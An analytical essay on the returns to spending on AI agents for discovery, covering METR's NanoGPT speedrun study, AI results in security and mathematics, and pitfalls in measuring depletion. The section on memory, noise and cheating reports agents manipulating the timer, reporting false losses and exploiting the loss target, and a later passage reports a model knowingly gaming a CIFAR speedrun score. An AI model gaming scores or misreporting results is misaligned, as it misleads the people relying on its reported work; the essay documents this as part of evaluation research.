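The price leaves out several other costs:

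- One contributor spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas in general. That is 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours of direct work on the six in the table. If everyone did as much, the price would be about $5,400 per 1%.
- His first record took about 70 hours, mostly to learn the program and how to submit to the contest. At METR's wage that is $10,500, more than any agent in the study could spend.
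- People who tried and never set a record do not appear in the estimate at all.

The human contributors' spending on computing is also missing, but it was small. Each spent $3,000 to $4,000 across all their records, mostly on experiments run on a single chip. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

### What $10,000 of agent work bought

METR ran six models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8, starting from record 78. Each had one run of up to five days and $10,000, using four machines with eight H100 chips each. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks this spending was wasteful and blames its own harness, which kept all four machines available throughout. The harness also prompted agents to continue when they declared themselves finished too soon.

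After the runs, METR did at least 40 more tests of every version that an agent had claimed as an improvement. Opus 4.8 made the program about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, equivalent to one or two typical human records. Their expenditure horizons, the budgets at which people catch up, were $3,300 and $2,300. Two other models had shorter horizons of at least $600, and GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 achieved no improvement.

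METR then asked the contest's maintainer which changes would be worth keeping. Of ten main changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the maintainer would have accepted seven, but described only three as good optimisations. For one of these, Opus 4.8 shortened the training schedule and gave a larger share of it to the last stage, when the model trains on longer passages. That saved about 60 training steps and 0.6 to 0.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 examined its timing logs and rewrote the code that feeds text to the chips, saving 0.4%. The maintainer called this the "coolest one", but said most of the agents' work was "mostly fiddling with knobs".

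The acceptable changes made up roughly 60% of the speedup from Opus 4.8 (0.9 percentage points) and 50% of the speedup from GPT-5.5 (0.5 percentage points). At METR's price, people could produce the same gains for about $2,250 and $1,250, so the horizons cannot exceed those amounts if only acceptable changes count. These lower figures are the fairer comparison, because every human record in the price estimate had already passed the maintainer's review.

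### How the horizon depends on the human price

METR recalculated the horizons with human labour priced at $1,000 and $10,000 per 1% improvement. Dividing each horizon by its price gives the percentage improvement the agent had made by that point.

| Human price of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain by then | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
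| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

For Opus 4.8, a tenfold increase in the human price raises the horizon by a factor of 120 because of the shape of the agent's curve. At $1,000 per 1%, people overtake the agent while it is still setting up. At $2,500 or more, they overtake it after its curve has gone nearly flat, so the horizon is roughly the agent's final gain multiplied by the human price. The $14,400 figure is extrapolated, since an agent could spend only $10,000.

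Two of these rows would lead a manager with $5,000 to opposite choices. At $2,500 per 1%, a person would achieve a 2% improvement and Opus 4.8 at most 1.44%. At $10,000 per 1%, the person would achieve 0.5% and the agent at least 1.32%. Given the uncertainty in the judge's correction alone, the horizon for Opus 4.8 could be below $2,100 or above $5,100. If the price should include background thinking, the horizon is between $7,100 and $7,800. A new recruit who needs 70 hours to learn the program would have made no improvement after $10,000, so the agent would be ahead at every budget METR tested.

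METR says that the order of the models stays roughly the same across the three prices, though GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead at the lowest. Each model was run only once, so that lead could be luck.

METR's broader conclusion, that autonomous agents had barely affected progress on the speedrun, is much more secure. Opus 4.8's gain of 1.5% is less than a fiftieth of what people had achieved since record 19, regardless of what either gain cost. At $2,500 per 1%, people could produce that 1.5% for about $3,750, so the horizon for Opus 4.8 could not rise above that amount even if its work cost almost nothing.

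As in the apple-picking example, the best budget for the agent is well below the horizon. If the curve for Opus 4.8 rose by the same amount with each doubling of spending between $120 and $3,300, the manager should have stopped the agent at about $900. People would have needed about $2,100 to match its gain of 0.85%, so the agent would have saved about $1,200.

### Memory, noise and cheating

METR first tried starting agents from record 12, a five-minute program from November 2024, but discarded those runs because the models had prior knowledge of later records. Opus 4.7 wrote "Let me apply known speedrun improvements" and then used a method from record 14. GPT-5.5 didn't mention earlier records, but several of its changes closely resembled those in later records. An agent that copies people's discoveries avoids the cost of making them, so its curve would greatly overstate the returns to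 its own work.

Record 78 was newer than the training data of every model except Opus 4.8, whose data ran to May 2026. When METR asked the models about later records, none identified any. That is reassuring, but a model can use an idea from a record without being able to identify the record, and Opus 4.8 also had the best result.

Noise caused a different problem. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 recorded steadily improving scores during their runs, but all of the improvement disappeared when METR repeated the tests. Training times and losses vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that keeps the best of many scores is partly selecting for luck. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants. If all of them had been useless and each score had a random error of 0.3%, the best would still have looked about 0.9% faster, nearly as much as the real gain. A curve of best scores so far can never fall, so this luck looks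 like progress with diminishing returns.

In early versions of the task, agents also tried to cheat by controlling the timer, starting from a model they had already trained and reporting a false loss. METR moved the timer and the scoring into files that agents couldn't edit, and checked that each model was untrained when the clock started.

Some changes that passed these checks still exploited the loss target. One stopped training at the first evaluation where the loss reached 3.28, and another switched off part of the training once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. The maintainer rejected both as brittle, though switching off parts of a model late in training can be a reasonable technique. The agents had credited each change with about half a percentage point.

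### Which account fits

METR describes the agents' curves as both "log-linear", which suggests repeated attempts, and "L-shaped", which suggests limited reach. Its sensitivity table helps to reconcile the two descriptions. Between $160 and $2,300, GPT-5.5 gained about 0.2 points with each doubling of spending. At that rate, the next two doublings would have added about 0.4 points, but they added 0.02. Opus 4.8 gained about 0.25 points per doubling up to $3,300 and only 0.12 in total after that. Both curves flatten even on a logarithmic axis, so limited reach fits the whole run better than repeated attempts do.

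The simplest shared-stock account fits the results badly. With β at zero, equal amounts of effort bring equal percentage gains, so an agent's second $5,000 should have bought the same percentage gain as its first. There is also little sign that experiments were scarce, since each agent had 32 chips and the contributors had usually used one.

Habit is harder to rule out as a cause of the plateau. Most of the variants GPT-5.5 tried combined the same three settings, and Opus 4.8 kept adjusting dozens of settings after its last useful change. A harness that cleared the agents' histories or told them to stop tuning might have raised the plateau. METR had earlier given agents one machine instead of four, and thought the extra machines made the agents' experiments slightly more ambitious, but it did not test other ways of organising the search.

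The starting program already contained agent work, which should shorten the horizon according to limited-reach theory. METR lists four earlier records (numbers 32, 60, 69 and 72) credited jointly to a person and an AI agent. In the list of records in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026), these cut the time by 1.2%, 0.9%, 0.5% and 1.3%, or 3.9% in total. That is more than twice what Opus 4.8 added. If Opus 4.8 could have made the same discoveries itself, it would have gained several times as much from a program without them. Nobody has run that comparison, and people may have used AI for other records without crediting it.

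METR judged all four of these records to be shallow or moderate in depth, but found that recent human records were much the same, so the agents' records are only weak evidence that agents find only shallow improvements. For one of the four, an agent called Station discovered that one of the program's settings had no effect, a fault people had overlooked for months, which is some evidence that agents can find things people miss.

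### Later runs with newer models

By mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes* listed no repeat of the study with newer models. The closest substitute is Prime Intellect's 153 runs from August, on the version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents had no internet access and started from a program that needed 3,290 steps. They were far behind the best human result of 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives the best run for each model.

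| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Length of run, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 |

Fable 5 removed 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the next 7.7 days. Its returns diminished, but it still removed about 90 steps with each doubling of time. Opus 4.8, which had nearly stalled in METR's study, removed more steps on its second and third days than on its first.

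The difference in starting points could explain this. Prime Intellect's agents started far behind people, and Prime Intellect found that every winning idea resembled an existing one. METR's agents started at the human record, where they needed something new. On the limited-reach account, an agent that starts far behind people has many more discoveries within its reach.

The final scores also overstate typical performance, because Prime Intellect usually continued only the most promising runs. Two runs of the same model and harness were about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, more than the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point. Nobody has estimated what human progress costs in this version of the contest, so the results do not give an expenditure horizon. At $3 per chip-hour, the chips for the longest Fable 5 run would have cost about $5,000, excluding the cost of the model itself.

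Going beyond the human record seems to cost much more. In Prime Intellect's earlier two-week project, where agents could copy human methods, the best result was 2,930 steps against a human record of 2,990. The project used about 14,000 chip-hours, or roughly $42,000 at the same price, for that 2% lead, though some of the money went on catching up and on a phase that produced no improvement. Prime Intellect also cites a test by the AI company Intology, in which agents with about 2.7 days on one machine recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

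A similar contest to train an image classifier suggests that newer models may get further. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with 100 million tokens each, could not improve on the best program. Fable cut the program's time from 1.98 seconds to 1.828 by training on shrunken images. Fable also gamed the score, sometimes knowingly, so people had to spend considerable time working out how much of the improvement was real.

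The NanoGPT record has fallen far below METR's starting point. Small changes took it from 85.56 to 67.56 seconds, and a set of new methods then cut it to 39.9. In October 2026 Brunborg described a program that takes 6.7 seconds, though it is unclear whether the contest has accepted it. The machines' CPUs had been mostly idle during training, so Brunborg used them to build a huge table of which tokens usually follow each short sequence in the training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

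At a constant $2,500 per 1%, going from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds would have cost about $440,000, far more than METR's estimate for all human work on the contest up to April. One person is unlikely to have spent that much. METR chose the speedrun partly because no record after the first 18 had cut the time by more than 8%, and it warns that its method works poorly when progress comes in large jumps. The straight human line described the 15 months before the study fairly well, but it would have forecast the next few months poorly. The cost of a further 1% from the new program is unknown for both people and agents. It could be low at first, because a new method brings new settings to tune.

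## The public record of AI discoveries

METR's August 2026 survey, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, covers public discoveries in software security, mathematics and optimisation, a much wider record than the single contest of the NanoGPT speedrun. METR looked for a change in the pace of discovery after January 2026, the date it picked as the point from which AI might have made a visible difference. AI agents gathered the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

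### Fast growth in security, little change in optimisation

The clearest change was in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. The fourth column shows how each partial count for 2026, extended to a full year, compares with the count for 2025.

| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | 2026 reports that credit AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
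| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL (encrypts data) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 10.9 times | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

Many of the new flaws are minor, but the number in cURL rated above "Low" rose from two to 14. Exploitation has grown more slowly so far, though it often comes months or years after discovery. The security company VulnCheck counted 45% more reported vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more exploited ones.

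Part of the surge may be due to more spending. In April Anthropic promised up to $100 million in model credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. We can tell from the counts that people and agents are finding many more flaws, but without a figure for total spending we can't tell what each one costs to find or whether that cost is rising.

Mathematics seems to have sped up too, though METR is less sure how to measure it. Researchers posted 377 combinatorics papers to the preprint server arXiv in January 2026 and 743 in July, but not every paper reports a discovery. Lists of open problems give a stricter test. Mathematicians resolved just under two problems a year from Ben Green's list of 100 between 2019 and 2025. After Green revised the list in December 2025, a user of GPT-5.4 Pro resolved one problem, three mathematicians resolved another, and OpenAI's Astra resolved half of a different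 one. METR found no solutions credited to AI on a list of 78 problems in computational geometry.

METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, and the only change credited to a language model made it 0.6% faster. Gurobi, a commercial program for optimisation problems, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its four annual releases from 2022 to 2025. That series stops just before the date METR chose, so it can't show an effect of AI in 2026. In a contest to train an image classifier quickly, an AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record time by about 23%, which is not an unusually large improvement for that contest.

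### Why cheap records did not speed up optimisation

In January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that TTT-Discover, which trains a model on the problem it is solving, had beaten the best known result on all five optimisation problems they tried, at about $500 a run. METR calls the result a puzzle, because at that price one might have expected new records on optimisation problems generally.

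METR suggests that companies may be keeping their best discoveries private, though they have announced a few. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made one part of Gemini's training software 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with work that made text generation over 15% more efficient. Secrecy could explain the missing progress in AI training, but it's a poor explanation for the missing progress in Stockfish, which is developed openly.

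For Stockfish, the amount of testing needed is a better explanation. TTT-Discover makes 25,600 attempts in a run, and the independent test behind METR's Stockfish series plays 20,000 games to rate each version. Testing every attempt that thoroughly would take 512 million games. A quick first filter would greatly reduce that number, but small gains in a strong chess program are hard to detect in a few games.

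Another explanation is that a method may find what it can on a problem and then stall, in which case the five records are five one-time gains. TTT-Discover's program for graphics chips ran about 18% faster than the best human entry. A one-time gain of that size in Gurobi would look like one good year of progress. Vulnerability counts differ because they include flaws from every program, and agents can search thousands of programs at once. That can't be the whole explanation, since the count for cURL, a single, heavily studied program, still quadrupled in six months. Running TTT-Discover again from its own records would show whether spending a second $500 brings any further improvement.

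### Campaigns on open mathematical problems

Some mathematics campaigns report how many problems the AI attempted as well as how many it solved. Several used problems from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands, and checked proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step.

| Campaign in 2026 | Attempted | Solved | Hit rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
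| Aletheia on Erdős problems, early in the year | 700 | 4 | 0.6% | Unknown |
| AlphaProof Nexus on Erdős statements, May | 353 | 9 | 2.5% | A few hundred dollars per success, without failures |
| AlphaProof Nexus on conjectures about integer sequences, May | 492 | 44 | 8.9% | Unknown |
| OpenAI's ten results, August | Unknown | 10 | Unknown | About $2,000, without failures |
| GPT-6 Astra on hard Erdős conjectures, September | 68 | 2 | 2.9% | About $20,000 |
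| The same conjectures with further attempts | 68 | 5 | 7.4% | Over $220,000 |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | 372 | 9.3% | Very roughly $100 to $1,000 per success |

None of these hit rates measures depletion, because the problems, models and budgets all changed between campaigns.

Google DeepMind ran the first two systems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) credits Aletheia with solving four problems on its own. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that the study's larger total, 13 out of 700, also includes answers already in the literature.

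AlphaProof Nexus combines Gemini 3.1 Pro with Lean, and the agent uses Lean's error messages to fix its proofs. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran it on every Erdős statement that volunteers had translated into Lean. Their cost of a few hundred dollars per solved problem excludes the 344 failures. If each search cost $300 whether or not it succeeded, the total was about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per success. The true figure is probably higher, because failed searches ran until they hit a limit.

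Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) say in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine successes come from only seven problems, four of which the agent unambiguously resolved.

Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried simpler agents on the nine statements. A basic agent that alternated between writing proofs and checking them solved all nine, though it cost more on the hardest. Versions built on smaller models solved none. On these statements, whether an agent could succeed depended on the model, and the harness mostly affected the cost. But a harness can also prevent an agent from solving a problem. The agent in *h1* (2026) failed every attempt at one of the nine because Lean timed out.

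On 1 August OpenAI published ten results by an internal version of Astra, on problems where the main result had not improved for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at about $2,000, or $200 each. The paper doesn't give the number of other problems the company tried. Alberto Romero quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company "did try other major problems without success". If the model solved one problem in 20, and failures cost as much as successes, the ten results cost $40,000 with failures included.

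**Hard problems on a fixed budget.** Adamczewski and Bloom designed their benchmark to record failures as well as successes. Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting conjectures still open in August 2026. Each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

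The test software mistakenly priced Astra's usage at another model's lower rates, so its failed attempts actually cost about $560, more than the budget allowed. The extra spending produced one more solution, at $405, which Adamczewski and Bloom left out of the official score.

They then gave Astra further attempts, often with more money, which brought the total to five solutions at a cost of over $220,000. The first two had cost about $10,000 each, counting failed attempts, and the next three cost roughly $67,000 each.

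Astra's success rate varied widely between conjectures. It solved one in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two of four, and two more in one of three each. It failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 others, so its average chance of success on those is probably below 2% per attempt.

The success rate per attempt could be zero. It could also be 1%, in which case 172 failures in a row would still happen about 18% of the time. At that rate, another 100 attempts per conjecture would solve about 35 of the 56, for roughly $1.7 million at $300 an attempt. On the limited-reach account, the same spending might solve none of them.

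A smaller test also shows returns falling steeply. First Proof is a set of problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro solved four of nine problems at about $12 per problem attempted, while an elaborate agent solved six at about $350. The single query therefore cost $27 per solution, and the agent's two additional solutions cost about $1,500 more each. The elasticity of problems solved with respect to spending is about 0.12.

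**FrontierMath: Open Problems.** Epoch AI expanded this benchmark to 50 problems in July 2026. A program can check each answer, typically by testing an object that nobody had constructed before. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, each model gets four runs per problem and can write up to a million tokens in each. At the November price of Claude Fable 5.2, the output tokens would cost at most $160 per problem. Epoch AI guesses that 10 to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect agent might solve only 30 to 45 of the 50.

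The benchmark's public record doesn't show what AI achieves with that budget, because Epoch AI stopped displaying failed attempts in June and also counts solutions from outside its own tests. In August it marked one problem as solved by AI after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude. They had constructed a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Order 668 had been the smallest unsolved case since 2005. In September Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label because people had closely directed the AI in several solutions.

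On 6 October OpenAI published its largest set of results so far. It had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer count results on 372 of them in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems attempted. Another 27% settle special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by 10 October.

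Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to one agent. Leech and colleagues estimate that each took about three hours of computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, the campaign cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result.

### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

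The most famous results are harder to put on a cost curve. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, cites an earlier Understanding AI report that the company had spent millions of dollars on it. That is about 10,000 times the average token cost of the August results. An agent that fails after spending $300 may therefore be far from its limit, although OpenAI may also have needed a better model than the one it used in August.

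On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, and by the next day independent mathematicians had verified it with several checking programs. Forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

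Alpöge guided much of the work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he started with an easier version of the question, then directed the work towards a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude supplied an essential step near the end. The result therefore belongs on a returns curve for people working with AI, which few experiments have measured.

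The case also provides little evidence about whether AI can find things that people can't. Hours later, the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is right, people could prove the hypothesis without AI too.

Results in these projects have become easy to check but not to understand. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of his proof passed 250,000 pages. If research yield means knowledge that mathematicians can use, their reading time may now be the scarce input.

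### Tao on the limits of AI in mathematics

In March the mathematician Terence Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had helped to solve about 50 Erdős problems, nearly all of them with almost no earlier literature. After that, solutions by AI alone had stopped. Tao knew of three attempts to run leading models on every problem in the list, and they had produced only minor observations. He compared AI tools to machines that can jump two metres high in a mountain range full of walls. They had cleared the low walls, and he thought they might solve a few more problems after the next big advance in models.

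That is almost exactly the apple-picking model. Tao also said that in systematic studies an AI tool solves 1 or 2% of the problems it tries. About 600 Erdős problems were left. If each still had a 1% chance of being solved in each sweep, one sweep should have solved about six and three sweeps about 18. The lack of any new solution suggests that most of the remaining problems were well beyond those models.

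Patel drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same picture. Once AI reaches a given level, a company can run as many copies as it can afford and solve every problem at that level. The level AI can reach then matters far more than its speed, as it does for the expenditure horizon.

By September Tao's description had changed. He wrote that AI had flattened differences in difficulty across many areas of mathematics, and that no clear frontier separated the problems it could solve from the ones it couldn't. He had no doubt that some problems were still too hard for AI. He attributed the lack of a clear frontier partly to how fast the technology was changing, and partly to companies that don't publish their failures or explain how they reached their solutions.

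The limited-reach account can still be true if Tao's later statement is right. It requires some discoveries to be out of an agent's reach, but it doesn't require anyone to know in advance which ones. The statement does make the model less useful in practice, because a manager who doesn't know which discoveries are out of reach can't calculate when to stop paying for agents and start paying people.

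The boundary of what AI can solve may also be blurred in reality. Among the hard Erdős conjectures, Astra solved two every time, three sometimes and 56 never. A sharp limit on what it can solve would explain the conjectures it always or never solved. The three it sometimes solved look more like a case of repeated attempts, where more spending buys more chances of success.

Tao added that promising problems had become the scarce resource, because even a rumour that someone is working on one can attract a massive AI effort. He worried that mathematicians would stop sharing good questions. If they do, returns to agents could fall while many solvable problems remain, as the scarce-inputs account predicts.

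### Single jumps or steady gains

The early months of 2026 best fit the prediction of a single jump. AI solved a burst of Erdős problems, and then progress by AI alone paused while models stayed much the same. For a rough comparison with the earlier pace, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that 111 problems on Bloom's website changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025. That is between five and six a month, though mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

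The comparison of models on the 68 hard conjectures supports the same conclusion, showing a clear improvement between generations. With the same budget, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none, while Astra solved two and could solve them again every time.

The record looks much smoother from May onwards. That month, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture and Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture. Astra's ten results followed in August, Navier–Stokes in September, the large release in October and the Riemann hypothesis in November. Several models produced these results in six months, so a series of single jumps could easily look like steady progress.

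Discoveries also led to more discoveries, which the simplest apple-picking model rules out. Within days of the unit distance result, mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems. One proof in the October release, about which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results from that release. Each jump could therefore keep leading to new results long afterwards, as people and agents build on the discoveries it produced.

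The record gives good reason to think that newer models can solve problems that older ones could not solve at the budgets tested. The evidence that progress stalls after each jump is much weaker, because the best example is a single pause in the spring of 2026, which new models soon ended. The evidence for steady gains from a fixed model is no better. Astra solved more conjectures with more money, but at several times the cost per solution. A company could learn more by keeping one model unchanged for a year and running it on the same list of problems every few months, with access to the latest published mathematics. If it kept solving additional problems, the gains would have to come from new mathematics or repeated attempts.

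## Why existing data do not give a rate of depletion

A rate of depletion measures how much less the same agent finds, for the same money, once the easier discoveries are gone. The campaigns in the previous section can't provide this rate because nearly every new campaign used a new model. Yield therefore changes both because fewer easy discoveries remain and because the agent looking for them is better.

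### Running the old model again

Suppose model A tries 1,000 open problems for $100,000 and solves 80. A year later a newer model, B, tries the remaining 920 for another $100,000 and solves 90. The hit rate has risen from 8% to 9.8%, and the cost per solution has fallen from $1,250 to about $1,110. Total spending has doubled and total solutions have risen from 80 to 170, an elasticity of about 1.1, so returns seem to be increasing slightly.

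Now suppose someone runs A again on the 920 problems, with another $100,000, and it solves only 8. A's hit rate has fallen from 8% to 0.9%. Doubling the spending on A alone would have raised its total from 80 to 88, an elasticity of 0.14. Depletion was therefore steep at fixed ability, but it was not visible in B's results because B solved 11 times as many of the remaining problems as A could.

Nobody could work this out from the first two campaigns, which would look the same in every row below.

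| Problems A solves in the rerun | A's hit rate on the 920 | Fall from A's original 8% | B's solutions for each of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 8.0% | None | 1.2 |
| 40 | 4.3% | 46% | 2.3 |
| 8 | 0.9% | 89% | 11 |

The fall in hit rate also depends on which model searches next. Suppose B, given the full list at the start, would have solved A's 80 problems as well as its own 90. Then A's campaign cut B's hit rate by 42%, from 17% to 9.8%, and A's own by 89%. The two falls should be equal if the shared-stock account is right, and A's should be much larger if the limited-reach account is right. B can't be tested on the original list now, because the 80 solutions are public. To measure B's starting rate, experimenters would have to set aside a random part of the list before A's campaign and give it to B later.

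Almost nobody reports a rerun. In the example, a rerun costs $12,500 per solution and mainly shows that an older product now fails on most of the problems it tries. Companies also retire old models and change their harnesses, so an exact repeat is difficult. Cost is a weaker reason not to do one, since a sample would be enough. Running A on a random 200 of the 920 problems would cost about $22,000 and should produce about two solutions if depletion is as steep as in the last row, or 16 if there is none.

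*OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, identifies two more basic gaps. Reports of solved problems do not list the problems the AI tried, and nobody systematically compares models on the same ones. Without that comparison, results that come from trying AI on more problems can be mistaken for improvements in the models. Replying to readers of an Understanding AI article, its author wrote that Levent Alpöge had reproduced five of OpenAI's ten August results with Claude Fable. An existing model could therefore produce half of them, although Alpöge knew that solutions existed and may have known what they looked like.

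Some studies run several models on the same list of problems. *h1* gave three models nine to 16 attempts each at the same six Erdős problems, with a cap of $300 per attempt, and counted the failures. But AlphaProof Nexus had already solved all six, so the results compare the models but don't show how hard the remaining unsolved problems are. Adamczewski and Bloom chose open conjectures, but the four other models solved none. A list for measuring depletion has to include problems that the old model can solve, because a hit rate that starts at zero can't fall.

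### Other distortions and their remedies

**Unpublished failures** make yield look too high. The same Understanding AI author guessed that the August results were at most 1 to 5% of the conjectures OpenAI tried. If the share was 1% and each failure cost as much as a success, each result cost $20,000 instead of $200.

Unreported attempts can distort the trend if disclosure changes between releases. OpenAI gave no number of attempts in August but gave one in October. Someone who took both releases at face value would see the success rate fall from 100% to 9%, and might attribute the drop to depletion. Publishing the list of problems before the first attempt, as medical researchers do when they register trials, would prevent this.

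**Missing costs** also inflate yield per dollar. *h1* points out that the published cost of the full AlphaProof Nexus agent leaves out AlphaProof, a separate system that the agent uses. Free credits for security research inflate the yield in the same way. If a subsidy ends between two campaigns, the fall in measured yield will look like depletion, while a growing subsidy will hide real depletion. Laboratories could avoid both errors by reporting tokens, chip-hours and hours of human work, so that readers can apply their own prices.

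**Falling token prices** also hide depletion. Fortune (2026) reports that the price of a token has dropped by more than 90% since 2023. Suppose a company runs the same model twice on the same list of problems, a few years apart, and solves 80 problems each time for $100,000. If tokens cost a tenth as much the second time, each solution took ten times as many. Yield per dollar stayed level only because prices fell, and it will drop if they stop falling. Valuing both runs at the token prices of a single date corrects for this. The correction works best within one model, because a token from a better model usually achieves more.

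**A changing mix of problems** can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose an agent solves 10% of easy problems and 1% of hard ones. It would solve 91 problems from a list of 900 easy and 100 hard ones, but only 19 if the proportions were reversed. The yield falls by almost four fifths with no depletion. A move into a fresh field would raise the yield and hide real depletion.

Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's October hit rate was far below the 45% in an earlier announcement. Without the list of problems behind each figure, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from harder problems. Tallies of successes are no more reliable. *From Solvers to Research* warns that a public wiki of AI work on Erdős problems mixes full, partial, incorrect and unverified results. The remedy is to use a fixed list of problems, have experts rate their difficulty in advance, and report results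 for each rating.

**Companies spend more where yields are high.** If agents find many flaws in one program, companies pay for more searching there, then move on when the flaws run out. The data then include plenty of spending at high yields and little at low ones, so returns seem to fall more slowly than they do. *How much has discovery accelerated?* lists uneven spending as one possible reason why discoveries grew so much faster in security than in optimisation.

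Resources can move within weeks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post about how its researchers use agents, describes a case from August, when the company restricted work on its Astra model. In a set of training workloads, Astra's share of the chips fell by 59% in a week, and other models took up about 85% of what it lost. Setting budgets at random would break the link between yield and spending, and fixing them in advance would at least weaken it.

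**Undeclared AI help** makes people look more productive and agents look worse. METR thinks that contestants' undeclared use of AI could conceivably explain the faster progress on the NanoGPT speedrun in late 2025 and early 2026. Undeclared human help makes agents look more productive, since a result that seems to need only a generic prompt may depend on a person's skill in choosing the problem and checking the answer. For 14 of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI, the credit names the finder's employer, an AI security company, but does not describe a method. Researchers could settle most of these questions with a log of human hours and agent tokens for each result.

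Developers can also restrict a model. METR's survey quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, which says the company limited the model's effectiveness on requests about developing leading language models. At first Anthropic didn't tell users when it was doing this. Outsiders who tested such a model on AI research would underestimate what Anthropic's staff could do with it, and a restriction added between two tests would look like depletion. Testers need either an unrestricted model or a full list of the restrictions.

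**Solutions in training data** raise the new model's yield and so hide depletion. Open problems offer some protection because a solution can't leak before someone finds it, though ideas that lead to it can leak earlier. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* mentions researchers who raised the possibility that key ideas behind an AI result came from their own unpublished work. Private problems and runs without internet access reduce the risk. Rerunning an old model also helps, because its training ended before the later discoveries.

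**Earlier results open up new problems,** which offsets depletion of the old ones. According to Leech and colleagues, four other papers in OpenAI's October release cite a new result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Some of B's 90 solutions might likewise depend on mathematics that did not exist when A first ran. To check, experimenters could run A twice on the leftover problems, first with only the literature it had originally and then also with everything published since. If A solved 8 and then 20, the 8 would measure how far the original stock had shrunk, and the extra 12 would measure what the new results had opened up.

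### Why long-run estimates of β are fragile

Economists have tried to measure depletion in human research over decades, usually by estimating β, the exponent in Jones's equation for how quickly ideas get harder to find. This exponent is hard to estimate because research effort and output have both risen steadily.

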